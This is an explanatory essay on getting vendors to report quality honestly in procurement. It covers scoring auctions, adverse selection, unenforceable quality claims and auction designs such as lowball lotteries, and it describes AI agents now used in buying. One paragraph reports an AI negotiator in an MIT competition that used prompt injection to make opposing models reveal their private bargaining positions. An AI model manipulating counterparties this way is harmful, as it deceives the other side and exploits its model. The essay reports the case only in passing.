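# Getting vendors to report quality truthfully when AI agents do the buying

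## What a buyer knows about quality, and what AI agents now do in procurement

Procurement is the process by which an organisation buys goods, services or building work from outside suppliers. Governments and large companies often do it by competition, in which the buyer publishes what it needs, vendors submit bids, and the buyer picks one by an announced method. A contest on price alone is easy to run because the winner must honour the price it bid. Many buyers also weigh quality, and for that they depend on *quality claims*, the statements vendors make in their bids about the quality of what they will supply. Vendors gain by exaggerating these claims, and economists who study auctions and contracts have long asked which rules would make honesty the vendor's best choice. Companies and governments now use AI models to read bids and bargain with suppliers, so the same question arises when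 software reads the claims.

### From notice to payment

A recent contract shows the stages. On 23 May 2025 the US Army asked for proposals to provide engineering and test support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A losing bidder protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears such complaints, so GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) makes much of the record public.

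The notice listed four factors: mission capability, past performance, small-business participation and cost. The first three together counted for significantly more than cost. Vendors had to explain how they would recruit and keep staff, who would report to whom, and how they would take over the work without disruption. Three vendors bid. An evaluation board wrote up the strengths and weaknesses of each proposal, and one official, the source selection authority, compared them and chose. Southwest Range Services won at $449.4 million, although Trax International had bid $420.0 million. The contract can run for about five and a half years if the Army uses every option. The Army reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fixed fee.

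Southwest Range, which already held the contract, promised in its proposal to keep its entire workforce, and the Army counted that promise as a "significant strength". Trax objected that its rival had offered to keep only 97 percent. GAO concluded from the proposal that 97 percent was the rate at the start of the earlier contract, in December 2019, and that the promise for the new one was 100 percent. GAO reviews whether an evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria, so it did not examine whether the staff would actually stay. Largely because of strengths like this one, the Army's official judged Southwest Range worth an extra $29.4 million.

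The claim can be much less detailed than a staffing plan. David Timm, a lawyer who litigates bid protests, describes another 2026 case in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid a 15 percent premium to a contractor that said it would use Google's Gemini model to keep documents up to date. The published criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found the agency's reasoning close enough to them.

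### What the vendor knows and the buyer does not

Vendors have private information about what a given quality costs them to produce and how good their product is. A firm that sells payroll software knows roughly how many support staff each customer will need and how often the program gets a payslip wrong. Competition reveals costs fairly well, because a vendor that bids low has to deliver at that price. No similar check applies to claims about payslip errors, so a vendor can claim any error rate without penalty unless the buyer can later show that the claim is false and make the vendor pay for it.

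*Enforceable quality* is quality that the buyer can measure and, if it falls short, use as grounds for refusing payment or claiming damages. For example, if a contract promises that a web service will run 99.9 percent of every month, the buyer can measure its uptime. Other problems appear only later, as when a roof fails in its ninth winter, long after the buyer has paid and perhaps after the roofer has gone out of business. Buyers never observe some kinds of quality at all. A company that hires specialists to look for security holes and then suffers no break-in cannot tell whether the search was thorough or the company was lucky. Economists use the term *hidden quality* when the vendor knows something about the product that the buyer cannot observe before awarding the contract, and perhaps not for a long time afterward.

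A single bid can mix all of these. The Army can count how many of Southwest Range's staff stay on, but it also credited the company with a significant strength for its streamlined layers of management, which the evaluators thought would "potentially" speed up decisions. Any such speedup seems hard to measure well enough to justify holding back a payment.

### Two vendors

To illustrate the incentives, suppose two vendors compete for one contract. All figures are in thousands of dollars.

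| | Cost to the vendor | Worth to the buyer | Gain if the two trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Vendor B | 50 | 70 | 20 |

Each vendor knows its own figures. The buyer knows that one product is good and the other poor, but it cannot tell which vendor has which before it awards the contract. Buying from A creates twice as much value as buying from B, so a well-run purchasing process should result in buying from A.

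Suppose first that the buyer ignores quality and holds a *second-price auction*, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid as its price. Vendor B, whose cost is 50, then does best to bid 50 whatever vendor A bids. If A bids 80, B wins and receives 80 whether it bids 50, 60 or 70, so bidding above cost gains nothing. It can also hurt, because if A bids 55 and B bids 60, B loses a contract on which it would have made 5. Bidding below cost can hurt too. If B bids 40 and A bids 45, B wins, receives 45 and loses 5.

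Economists call a rule *incentive compatible* when reporting the truth is each participant's best choice. If a buyer asks each vendor its cost and pays that figure plus ten percent, the rule is not incentive compatible, because every vendor that expects to get the work has a reason to overstate its cost.

In the second-price auction, the vendors bid their true costs, but the buyer still makes a bad purchase. A bids 80 and B bids 50, so B wins and is paid 80 for a product worth 70. This is *adverse selection*, in which a buyer who cannot tell good from bad offers terms that favour the worse vendor. If the buyer refuses to pay more than 70, A cannot cover its cost of 80 and stays away, leaving only the poor product.

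If the buyer asks vendors about quality and relies on their answers, B can profit from a false claim that takes almost no effort to make. When both vendors answer honestly, A wins. It can cut its price as far as 80 and leave the buyer 40 better off, whereas B can leave the buyer only 20 better off even by selling at cost. An honest B therefore earns nothing. If B instead claims that its product is also worth 120 and the buyer believes it, the two products look identical, so B wins by pricing just under 80. B then makes a profit of about 30, and the buyer loses about 10.

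Even when bids are honest, the buyer is still at risk. Suppose A wins on a truthful claim of 120 and then, after signing the contract, saves 30 by shipping a product like B's, which costs 50 to make. This is *moral hazard*, the temptation to do less than promised once the other side can no longer see or control what one does. It concerns how the winner behaves after the award, whereas adverse selection concerns which vendor wins. A check that prevents one may not prevent the other. For example, an inspector who certifies A's sample before the award has not checked what A will ship afterwards.

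### What AI agents do in late 2026

Some companies now let software commit them to a deal. Walmart uses agents from Pactum, built on large language models, to negotiate "tail-spend" contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Tail spend consists of small purchases that seldom justify a human buyer's time. Boeing, BP and other large buyers use tools from Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit to manage procurement negotiations. Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators on a large scale, and the resulting terms bind both parties, as PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

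It is less clear how well such agents handle private information. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which reports an economic test of them, earlier evaluations had not established whether they bargain coherently in real contracting settings. PYMNTS describes a competition led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT in which AI negotiators faced each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, but one of the high performers used prompt injection (text planted so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction) to get its opponents to reveal their private bargaining positions. A human buyer who keeps a price limit secret does not usually face that risk.

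Public buyers have been more cautious, at least in their stated policies. US Special Operations Command told bidders for one 2026 contract that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check them against the requirements and point out possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but that officials alone would make the final judgments. It also described the tool as output-only, with no generated report data saved, as the law firm Burr & Forman noted in *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* Part of the pressure to automate comes from machine-written bids. Wilkinson reported in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (2026) that, according to a Transportation Department adviser, requests that once drew perhaps 10 responses now draw 500.

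Timm reviewed the public inventories in which civilian agencies list their uses of AI, and found more than 50 entries from 2026 that involve procurement or administrative work and use generative, agentic or language-processing AI. The Department of Energy lists a tool for vendor compliance. The Department of Health and Human Services lists one that assists reviews and helps draft technical evaluation documents, so a model is used very close to the scoring step.

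How much protection the division of labour gives depends on what the official reads. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) separates software that applies fixed rules, such as counting pages or finding a missing form, from generative models that summarise a proposal or suggest its weaknesses. In its hypothetical case, a model condenses twenty proposals of several hundred pages each, and a losing bidder complains that the summary left out what set its bid apart. The officials still read the proposals and assign the ratings themselves, yet they struggle to explain why the tool favoured some passages over others. With less time, they would judge only the claims that the summary kept. The model would then be a large part of the *evaluator*, the person, formula or program that scores the bids, whatever the solicitation says about final decisions.

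### The American argument over rules

As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that lawyers and industry figures were pressing for standards from the FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for most federal buying. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued AI terms that month. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes them as a step ahead of formal rulemaking, and they took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). But these terms apply to new contracts and the vendors who sign them. Timm complained that the June draft required disclosures from contractors using generative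 AI but none from the agency about its own use.

Older rules cover part of the gap. The regulation already requires human evaluators to exercise independent judgment and document it. Two 2025 memos from the White House budget office add requirements for civilian agencies. When AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the agency must label the use "high-impact", disclose it in the solicitation and manage the risk. Timm thinks bid evaluation plainly qualifies, but agencies had given that label to only one of the 50-odd uses he counted. The few solicitations that warn bidders about AI all come from the Defense Department, which the memos exempt. An agency could argue that an AI summary is only one input and that the decision rests on the official's judgment, but outsiders can't check this without a record of what the model produced and what the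 official changed.

In the White Sands contract competition, the Army marked Trax down for proposing to mirror the range's own organisational structure, then conceded during Trax's protest that this was a mistake. GAO denied the protest in May 2026, calling the error harmless because the selecting official had not relied on it in comparing the bids. Trax sued in late July. According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), Trax calls the weakness a "classic AI hallucination", meaning a fabrication by a language model, that nobody on the evaluation board checked. The Army says that the selecting official did not use AI, and Trax says that the Army would not tell it whether the board did, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. The hallucination is so far only an allegation, and a human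 evaluator could also have made up the weakness.

In an earlier protest, Salient CRGT, which had lost an order for cloud services, alleged that a Defense Department agency had let AI do its evaluators' work. GAO denied the protest in January 2026. Timm says the company had dropped the AI argument for lack of evidence, though Defense One reports that GAO dismissed that argument. Ira Rushing, a lawyer interviewed by Federal News Network, expects the burden to shift to agencies, which will have to show that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output or the award will look arbitrary.

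Nearly all of this argument concerns the losing bidder's complaint that software misread an honest proposal. Disclosure and human review are sensible answers to that complaint, but they do little for a buyer who faces vendor B. An official who approves a summary in which both products are worth 120 gives B the contract, just as the software would have, and B still makes its 30. Commerce Department staff have drafted wording, which they present as an idea and not as policy, that would make vendors disclose any AI they used to write a bid (*Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, 2026). Knowing who or what drafted a claim does not settle whether it is true. The harder problem is whether a buyer can choose its scoring rule, checks and penalties so that B no longer gains by writing 120, even when an AI model evaluates the bids.

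## Scoring auctions: bidding on price and quality together

In a *scoring auction*, each bid names a price and a quality, a published rule combines them into one score, and the best score wins. A simple case is "A+B bidding", which many US highway agencies use for road repairs. A contractor bids a price and a number of days. The agency multiplies the days by an estimate of what each day of delay costs drivers, adds the price, and gives the job to the lowest total. Asker and Cantillon (2008) reported in *Properties of scoring auctions* that 38 states were using the method by 2003 on large projects where time was critical.

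The White Sands competition was not a scoring auction in this sense, because the Army ranked its factors but published no formula. No vendor could work out how many dollars a better staffing plan was worth. Asker and Cantillon call this a beauty contest. In a scoring auction, vendors can calculate that value, so their behaviour is much easier to predict.

### Che's model

Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, supplied the standard model. A vendor chooses a quality *q* and a price *p*. Producing quality *q* costs it *c(q, t)*, where *t* is a number that only the vendor knows and that stands for how expensive it finds the work. The buyer publishes a rule *s(q)*, which states how much money each level of quality counts for, and scores every bid as

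S = s(q) − p.

The highest score wins. A winner that receives price *p* and delivers quality *q* earns *p − c(q, t)*.

Suppose a vendor has decided to reach some score *z*, for whatever reason. It can do so with high quality at a high price or low quality at a low price, as long as *p = s(q) − z*. Putting that price into the profit gives

profit = s(q) − c(q, t) − z.

The target *z* reduces profit by the same amount whatever quality the vendor picks. The vendor therefore does best to choose the quality that maximizes *s(q) − c(q, t)*, however aggressively it bids. To make this choice, it needs to know the scoring rule and its own costs, but nothing about its rivals.

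For example, suppose vendor A from the last section, whose product costs $80,000 and is worth $120,000 to the buyer, could also make a basic or premium version. Suppose also that the buyer scores quality at exactly what it is worth to them.

| Version of A's product | Cost to A | Worth to the buyer | A's profit at a target score of 20 | A's profit at a target score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | 70 | 0 | −10 |
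| Standard | 80 | 120 | 20 | 10 |
| Premium | 110 | 140 | 10 | 0 |

If A aims for a score ten points higher, its profit falls by ten on every version, so the standard version is still the most profitable. That version also creates the most value for the buyer and A together, 40. When the scoring rule matches the buyer's valuation, each vendor's self-interest leads it to offer the quality the two sides would have agreed on if they had pooled their information.

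The vendor must still choose a price. Let *k* be the largest value of *s(q) − c(q, t)* that a vendor can reach, which is 40 for A and 20 for B. This is the highest score the vendor can offer without losing money. In a *second-score auction*, the bidder with the highest score wins but only has to match the runner-up's score. If the best rival score is *z*, the winner earns *k − z*, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. The vendor wants to win when *k* is above *z* and lose when it is below, and a bid of exactly *k* does this against every possible rival. To bid *k*, the vendor names the quality that reaches *k* and asks for a price equal to its true cost. This is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the others do.

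When both vendors report quality honestly, A offers a product worth 120 at a price of 80 and scores 40, while B offers one worth 70 at 50 and scores 20. A wins, and the buyer pays it 100, the price at which A's score would fall to 20. A makes a profit of 20 and the buyer gains 20. In the price-only auction, the same buyer paid 80 for B's product and lost 10.

As in the second-price auction, A cannot gain by misreporting its cost. If it asks for more than 80, it is still paid 100 when it wins, but it risks losing to a closer rival. If it asks for less, it risks winning at a price below its cost.

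### Vendors who differ in several ways

Che's model describes a vendor's private information with a single number, *t*, but real vendors can differ in more than one way. One road contractor may have cheap materials but no spare crews, so its basic price is low but each day saved is expensive. Another may be the reverse. Asker and Cantillon let vendors differ in any number of such ways and asked whether Che's results still hold.

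It does, because two contractors with quite different cost structures but the same *k* face the same choice between a higher chance of winning and a higher profit. Asker and Cantillon call *k* the vendor's *pseudotype* and prove that every equilibrium of the auction has the same outcome as an equilibrium in which vendors' bids depend only on their pseudotypes. A contest over price, speed and materials then becomes an ordinary auction for a single object, and known results about such auctions carry over.

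In a *first-score auction*, the usual format, the winner receives the price it bid. Vendors ask for more than their cost, since a bid at cost earns nothing, and each has to guess how much more it can ask and still win. One of these results is that first-score and second-score auctions leave the buyer equally well off on average if the vendors' pseudotypes come from the same distribution. Vendors' markups in a first-score auction match, on average, the amount above its bid that the buyer pays the winner of a second-score auction.

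The proof requires that the score fall one for one with price and that vendors' private information be independent, so that a firm learns nothing about its rivals' costs from its own. If the buyer instead divides quality by price, as the Japanese government does in auctions discussed below, the amount a vendor can charge for an extra unit of quality depends on the score it is aiming for, so its choice of quality is no longer separate from how aggressively it bids. Independence fails when, say, a steel shortage raises all vendors' costs together. In *The design of multidimensional auctions* (1997), Branco studied one form of correlation between vendors' costs and found that the buyer needs two stages to get its best result, first choosing a firm and then bargaining with it over quality. Even with correlated costs, a truthful bid remains the best reply in a second-score auction, because that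 result does not depend on what the vendor believes about its rivals.

Asker and Cantillon also compared scoring with the main alternatives. Many buyers set a minimum standard and take the cheapest bid that meets it, so every vendor supplies exactly the minimum, because higher quality raises its costs without helping it win. Under a scoring rule, each vendor offers the quality at which it can give the buyer the most, and a stronger runner-up leaves the buyer better off. Asker and Cantillon prove that scoring with the buyer's true valuation always beats minimum standards on average. Compared with beauty contests, it does at least as well in an open auction with rising bids and strictly better in a sealed auction with second-price rules.

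### Why a buyer might count quality for less than it is worth

Che's best-known result is that the buyer does better when its published scoring rule rewards quality somewhat less than the buyer truly values it. In the running example, A's profit of 20 comes from its lead over B, and most of that lead comes from quality. Suppose the buyer counts quality at 80 percent of its worth. A's standard version now scores 96 − 80 = 16 and B's product scores 56 − 50 = 6. A still wins, but it matches B's score at a price of 90 instead of 100, so the buyer keeps 30.

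The buyer can discount quality too heavily. At half weight, A's basic version scores better than its standard one. Both vendors then offer a product worth 70 at a price of 50, so the buyer keeps 20 again and nobody makes the better product. The best weight in this example is just above 60 percent, but a buyer would have to know both vendors' costs to find it. In general, the discount gives up some value to reduce the strongest vendors' profits, and its best size depends on how much vendors differ.

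The buyer must also stick to its rule. Suppose B's cost turned out to be 38. Under the 80 percent rule, B would beat A by 18 to 16, although A's offer is better for the buyer. A buyer that could quietly switch back to its real preferences would do so, and vendors who expected this would ignore the published weight. Asker and Cantillon point out that public buyers can commit fairly easily because the call for bids is legally binding. A private company might need a contract with the bidders, backed by an outside auditor, or a reputation built through repeated purchases.

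*Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) works out how much a buyer loses by using a simple scoring rule instead of the optimal mechanism, the set of rules that leaves the buyer best off on average. It considers vendors with two private costs, a fixed cost and a cost per unit of quality, each either high or low. The optimal mechanism is complicated because it changes with the number of vendors and the exact distribution of costs, and in most cases no simple auction reproduces it.

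They then measured how much of the "strategic surplus" scoring auctions capture. This surplus is how much more the buyer gains from the optimal mechanism than from an efficient auction, which always picks the most valuable vendor and quality. In their simulations, all with two vendors, the best scoring auction captured more than two thirds of it on average. The average ranged from 60 to 98 percent in the core cases, depending on the assumed cost distribution. The worst single result was about 13 percent, in a market where vendors with low fixed costs tended to have high quality costs. A buyer that captures none of the surplus still does as well as under the efficient auction, which it can run by using a scoring rule that matches its true valuation.

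The figures describe the best possible scoring rule, which a real buyer will not find. Asker and Cantillon also tried a crude rule that counts quality at 95 percent of its worth. It captured about 60 percent of the surplus when the discount changed which vendor won. When the discount changed only the quality supplied, the crude rule did not reliably beat the truthful one. Bargaining with vendors one at a time did much worse, often worse than the efficient auction. For a buyer, making vendors compete on a published rule seems to matter more than fine-tuning the rule.

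### Costs that losers pay too

Che's model and Asker and Cantillon's assume that only the winner pays for quality. But a firm builds up experience and a record of past performance before it bids, and it bears that expense even if it loses. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) adds such costs to the model. A vendor that spends 10 on quality before each bid and wins one contract in four must recover 40 from each win. The best quality for a vendor to offer then depends on its chance of winning, so it can no longer choose quality separately from price, as it could in Che's model.

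If the buyer treats all vendors alike, a scoring auction is still the best design, and it still rewards quality no more than the buyer values it. But the ideal quality falls as more firms compete, because each expects to win less often. As the number of bidders grows, the buyer should reward quality more steeply if firms differ mainly in their production costs, and less steeply if they differ mainly in the costs they sink beforehand. If firms differ equally in both, the best rule doesn't depend on the number of bidders. In that case, if vendors' types are also spread evenly and their costs rise in proportion to type, the buyer should count quality at half its value to the buyer. Half was too little for vendors A and B, so a weight that suits one market may be wrong in another.

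Treating vendors alike may be a mistake. If vendors have little private information, competition mostly makes several firms pay for the same preparation, and the buyer does better to name one supplier in advance. For two firms, Andreyanov and colleagues find designs between a symmetric auction and a single supplier, such as a minimum score combined with a bonus for a favoured firm that clears it. In one worked case, such a design left the buyer about 3 percent better off than either alternative, which is a small gain for a rule that would be hard to defend to the losing firm.

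### Evaluators who disagree

Most quality scores require judgment, unlike the count of days in an A+B auction, and evaluators often disagree about the same proposal. In Florida highway auctions, differences between reviewers of the same proposal made up about half of all the variation in quality scores, according to earlier research cited in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions* (Sano and Tsuruoka, 2025). Sano and Tsuruoka added a random error to the buyer's reading of each bid and studied how vendors would respond.

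In the second-score auction, if an error favours B, A must beat B's score plus the error, and if A wins, that same sum sets its price. Bidding true cost is still best whatever the sum is, so A doesn't need to know the error or its likely size. This holds for any pattern of random error and any number of bidders.

In the first-score auction, vendors cut their prices less when luck plays a part, because a lower price then improves their odds of winning by less. Sano and Tsuruoka solved the case of two bidders when every error within a fixed range is equally likely. Suppose vendors' best scores are spread evenly between 20 and 40, and errors can move the gap between two bids by up to 20 in either direction. In the second-score auction, vendor A bids its best score of 40, vendor B bids its best score of 20, and A always wins. The first-score formula gives bids of 15 and 5. This halves the gap,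 so A wins only three times in four, and the buyer keeps 12.5 on average, compared with 20 in the second-score auction.

This breaks the equivalence between the two formats and favours the second-score auction. Sano and Tsuruoka know of no public buyer that uses it, although search engines sell advertising by a very similar method. Lack of trust may be one obstacle, because the winner's price depends on a rival's score, which the buyer alone assigns. Asker and Cantillon raise a similar worry about second-price contests with an unannounced scoring rule, where the buyer must convince vendors that it will not inflate the runner-up's score.

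The proof covers only errors that do not depend on the bids. Within that limit, the result looks encouraging for AI evaluators, whose scores also vary from one reading to the next. But if a vendor can write its proposal so that the model errs in its favour, the error depends on the bid and the proof does not apply.

### A laboratory test of the weights

Albano, Cipollone and colleagues tested whether people bid as the models predict in *Scoring rules in experimental procurement* (2024). They recruited 90 students in Rome and put them in groups of five, and each group bid in 11 rounds for a contract worth €10. The computer assigned each bidder a quality level, and the bidder chose only the discount. Higher quality cost more to supply. Quality counted for two thirds of the score and the discount for one third in some groups, and the weights were reversed in the others.

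The bidder with the highest potential score won 95 percent of the auctions when quality had the larger weight. When the discount had the larger weight, that bidder won 43 percent and the second-ranked bidder won almost as often. The difference comes mostly from the scoring rule. A heavy weight on quality puts the strongest bidder so far ahead that it can win even with a poorly chosen discount, while a heavy weight on price gives several bidders nearly the same potential score, so small mistakes decide who wins. The strongest bidder won less often under the price-heavy rule even though bids came closer to the theoretical prediction.

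Albano and colleagues also calculated how each type of buyer would fare under the other's scoring rule, and both did better with the rule that matched their own preferences. This does not refute Che's advice to shade the weight on quality. Moving from one rule to the other changes the value of quality relative to price by a factor of four, far more than a modest discount, and the students could not adjust their quality in response. The experiment does suggest that a buyer does worse when it badly misstates its preferences. Students could not lie about quality, because the computer had assigned it.

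### Japan's switch to scoring

The largest body of field evidence comes from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation, which runs about 15,000 construction auctions a year worth about 1.7 trillion yen. Until 2005 it almost always chose the lowest bid. It then moved to scoring, starting with large projects. A proposal that just meets the standard gets 100 points, and engineers add points for improvements such as less disruption to traffic. The ministry then divides the points by the price, so a proposal with 110 points at 100 million yen beats a standard one at 91 million yen.

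Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that prices fell after a switch from price-only to scoring auctions. Economic theory suggests they should rise, because firms compete by offering better and more expensive work. Winning bids averaged 94.7 percent of the ministry's reserve price (the most it would pay) in price-only auctions and 89.5 percent in scoring auctions. Part of the gap reflects different projects and firms, and after adjusting for these they estimate the difference at about two percentage points.

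Their explanation is that the firms had been colluding. In a price-only auction, a cartel can agree who will win and at what price, and see at once if a member undercuts the deal. Under scoring, a member can keep to the agreed price but submit a better proposal than agreed. The ministry published prices and points but not the proposals, so the other members could not tell whether a firm had cheated or the engineers had just happened to like it, which made the agreement harder to keep.

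Several patterns support this reading. Winning bids fell further in work where the points were less predictable. Firms that had recently taken part in scoring auctions also won at lower prices in the remaining price-only auctions, by about 1.6 to 2.8 points, which fits with the cartel having become less valuable to its members. The ministry was opening more auctions to all qualified firms at the same time, which could have lowered prices by itself, but most of the large contracts were already open in most regions, and prices there fell when scoring began. Reserve prices for work the ministry bought every year barely moved.

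Ortner and colleagues conclude that a little unpredictability in scoring can help a buyer who suspects a cartel, and that publishing an exact formula or firms' proposals may help the cartel. This conflicts with lawyers' demands for openness in AI evaluation. It also suggests that if vendors can run the scoring model themselves and reproduce its scores, a cartel could check its members' promises much more easily. The finding may not apply widely, though, because the ministry's engineers worked anonymously, and subjective points could have the opposite effect where vendors can bribe the people who award them.

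The Japanese evidence concerns prices. The data contain bids and points, so they cannot show whether contractors who earned points for promising to limit traffic disruption actually did so.

### The promise inside the bid

Every result so far depends on the winner supplying the quality it bid. Asker and Cantillon explicitly assume in their 2010 paper that quality is "contractible", or enforceable. Andreyanov and colleagues assume that the buyer observes quality perfectly. Sano and Tsuruoka let the buyer misjudge a proposal, but the winner still delivers what it proposed. The assumption is reasonable for A+B bidding, where a highway agency can count the days and charge for late ones. It is much less reasonable for a promise to keep staff or to hold payslip errors below some rate.

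Che's derivation assumes from the start that a vendor delivers the quality it bids. The cost *c(q, t)* is the cost of the quality named in the bid, so a vendor that names a higher quality raises both its score and its cost, and this tradeoff leads it to make an honest offer. If B can claim a product worth 120 and deliver its usual one, its cost stays at 50 and its best score becomes 70. Naming its true cost is still B's dominant strategy, so it does, and it beats A's 40. As before, B makes 30 and the buyer loses 10, even though B reported its cost truthfully.

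## When a quality claim cannot be enforced

When vendor B copies A's quality claim and the buyer believes it, quality adds 120 to both scores, so price alone again decides the scoring auction (figures are in thousands of dollars). B wins and earns its 30, and the buyer pays 80 for something worth 70.

### Why new weights do not help

Giving claimed quality less weight does not help a buyer who suspects exaggeration. At a weight of *w*, A's best score is 120*w* − 80 and B's is 120*w* − 50. B leads by 30 at every weight, so it can always match A's best score at a price of 80. A pass mark or a bonus for top ratings also fails, because B can write the highest-scoring claim as easily as A can. This is true whether an official or an AI model awards the points, if they depend only on the text of the bid.

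The problem goes beyond scoring formulas. Take any procedure in which the buyer's payment depends on the vendors' statements and never on the quality they deliver, and suppose it is incentive compatible, so that both vendors answer honestly. A then has some chance of winning, *P_A*, and some average payment, *T_A*, counting zero when it loses. B has *P_B* and *T_B*. Neither vendor can gain by posing as the other, so

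T_A − 80 P_A ≥ T_B − 80 P_B

T_B − 50 P_B ≥ T_A − 50 P_A.

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves 30 *P_B* ≥ 30 *P_A*, so B's chance of winning must be at least as high as A's. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) gives the general version, a standard result that vendors report truthfully only if the chance of winning never rises with cost. The buyer can therefore get honest answers only by promising not to use them in A's favour.

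The buyer can give A at most an even chance of making the sale. Suppose the buyer knows that one vendor has a cost of 50 and the other 80, but not which is which. It could offer 80 to a vendor chosen by coin toss, gaining 40 if it gets A's product and losing 10 if it gets B's, for an average gain of 15. It could instead offer 50, which only B would accept, and gain 20 by buying the poor product at a low price. Either offer beats the auction, which loses 10.

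The coin toss creates more total value, an average of 30 against 20, but B keeps much of it because it receives 80 for work that costs 50. If A's product were worth 150 instead of 120, the toss would give the buyer 30 on average and would be the better choice. The buyer does equally well with either method when A's product is worth 130.

### Competition on price selects the worst vendor

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, worked out when a buyer who cannot enforce quality claims should not use an auction. In their setting, each seller privately knows the quality of its own product. If better products cost more to supply, the seller with the worst product tends to bid lowest, so competition lowers both price and quality. In the working-paper version, Manelli and Vincent (1992) concluded that an auction is the best method in only a small class of settings.

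In another plausible class, the best method is to make each vendor in turn a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. Suppose ten vendors could do a job and the buyer offers 80. The first vendor whose cost is below 80 accepts, so the buyer gets a typical member of the group willing to work for that price. An auction with a ceiling of 80 would pick the cheapest member of the same group. The auction usually costs less, but if the cheapest vendor is also the worst, the buyer gets a better product by making offers.

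Whether the better product justifies the higher price depends on how fast quality rises with cost. To buy from a vendor whose cost is *c*, the buyer must offer at least *c*, and vendors with lower costs can then hold out for more than they need. Economists subtract this extra payment from the gain on the trade and call what remains the *virtual surplus*:

virtual surplus = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c).

Here *v(c)* is the value to the buyer of a product from a vendor with cost *c*, *F(c)* is the share of vendors with costs below *c*, and *f(c)* is the density of vendors at cost *c*. If costs are spread evenly from zero upward, the last term, *F(c)/f(c)*, equals *c*, and the virtual surplus is *v(c)* − 2*c*. It rises with cost only where an extra dollar of cost adds more than two dollars of value to the buyer.

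If the virtual surplus falls as cost rises over the whole range of costs, a second-price auction with a reserve price is best for the buyer. If it rises over the whole range, the buyer does best to choose a vendor at random, at a price that all of them would accept. Both results come from Manelli and Vincent, and Zhang also derives them as special cases. A's cost is 30 dollars higher than B's and its worth is 50 dollars higher, or about 1.67 dollars of quality per dollar of cost. That is enough for choosing at random to create more total value than buying from B, but not enough for the buyer to prefer it.

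### A floor price and a lottery

Many markets probably lie between these extremes. Spending a little more on a very cheap product may improve it greatly, while spending more on a good one adds less. In that case, the virtual surplus first rises and then falls. Giuseppe Lopomo, Nicola Persico and Alessandro Villa designed the *lowball lottery auction* for this case in 2023. Zhang describes it as a second-price auction with a reserve price and a published floor below which nobody may bid.

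A vendor whose cost is below the floor does best by bidding the floor. If several vendors bid the floor, the buyer picks one of them at random. Vendors with costs between the floor and the reserve price bid their true costs and compete as usual. The lottery stops price competition among the lowest-cost vendors, where a low bid is most likely to mean a bad product.

For example, suppose that two vendors have costs anywhere between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and that a product costing *c* is worth 4*c* − *c*²/50 to the buyer, a curve scaled up from one Zhang uses as an illustration. A product that costs 25 is then worth 87.5, one that costs 50 is worth 150, and one that costs 100 is worth 200. The buyer gains 33.3 on average from an ordinary second-price auction, and the same from a random draw at a price of 100. With a reserve price of 100 and the best floor for the buyer, which is 75,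 the lowball lottery raises the average gain to 36.8.

If the two costs are 20 and 60, the buyer in an ordinary auction pays 60 for a product worth 72, a gain of 12. In the lottery, the buyer pays 75 for a product worth 72 or 168, an average gain of 45. But if the costs are 10 and 20, the buyer gains 18 in the auction and loses 20 on average in the lottery, paying 75 for a product worth 38 or 72. The floor is better only on average, which may be little comfort to an official who has to defend one bad purchase.

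### Gaps in the permitted bids

In some markets quality matters most at the top of the range. Zhang's example is a machine whose rate of breakdown falls steadily as the maker spends more on it, so each improvement adds more to its expected working life than the one before. With costs again evenly likely between 0 and 100, the machine is worth about 75 if it costs nothing to make, 102 if it costs 35, and 303 if it costs 100. Price competition always favours the less reliable machine, which does little harm among cheap machines but a lot among expensive ones.

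A floor price would not help here because it would suppress competition among low bids rather than high ones. Zhang proposes a *bid-restricted auction*, in which vendors may bid only within certain intervals. In the example, a vendor may bid anything up to 34.6, or exactly 100. The lowest bid wins, the buyer breaks ties at random, and the winner normally receives the second-lowest bid. A vendor whose cost lies in the gap rounds its bid up to 100, so if both vendors' costs are in the gap, they tie and the buyer picks one at random.

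The rounding gives some vendors a reason to underbid. A vendor with a cost of 50 that ties at 100 wins half the time and earns 25 on average. If it bid 34, it would win for certain, and if the buyer then paid the runner-up's bid of 100, it would earn 50. Zhang therefore reduces the winner's payment to 67.3, halfway between 34.6 and 100, when one vendor bids in the lower interval and the other bids 100. Underbidding would then earn the vendor only 17.3, so it stays at 100. With this correction, bidding true cost, or rounding it up when it falls in a gap, is a dominant strategy.

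The buyer gains 44.8 on average in this example, compared with 41.3 from an ordinary second-price auction and 39.4 from a random draw. Zhang proves that some bid-restricted auction is best for the buyer under mild conditions. The lowball lottery is the special case with a single interval that starts above zero.

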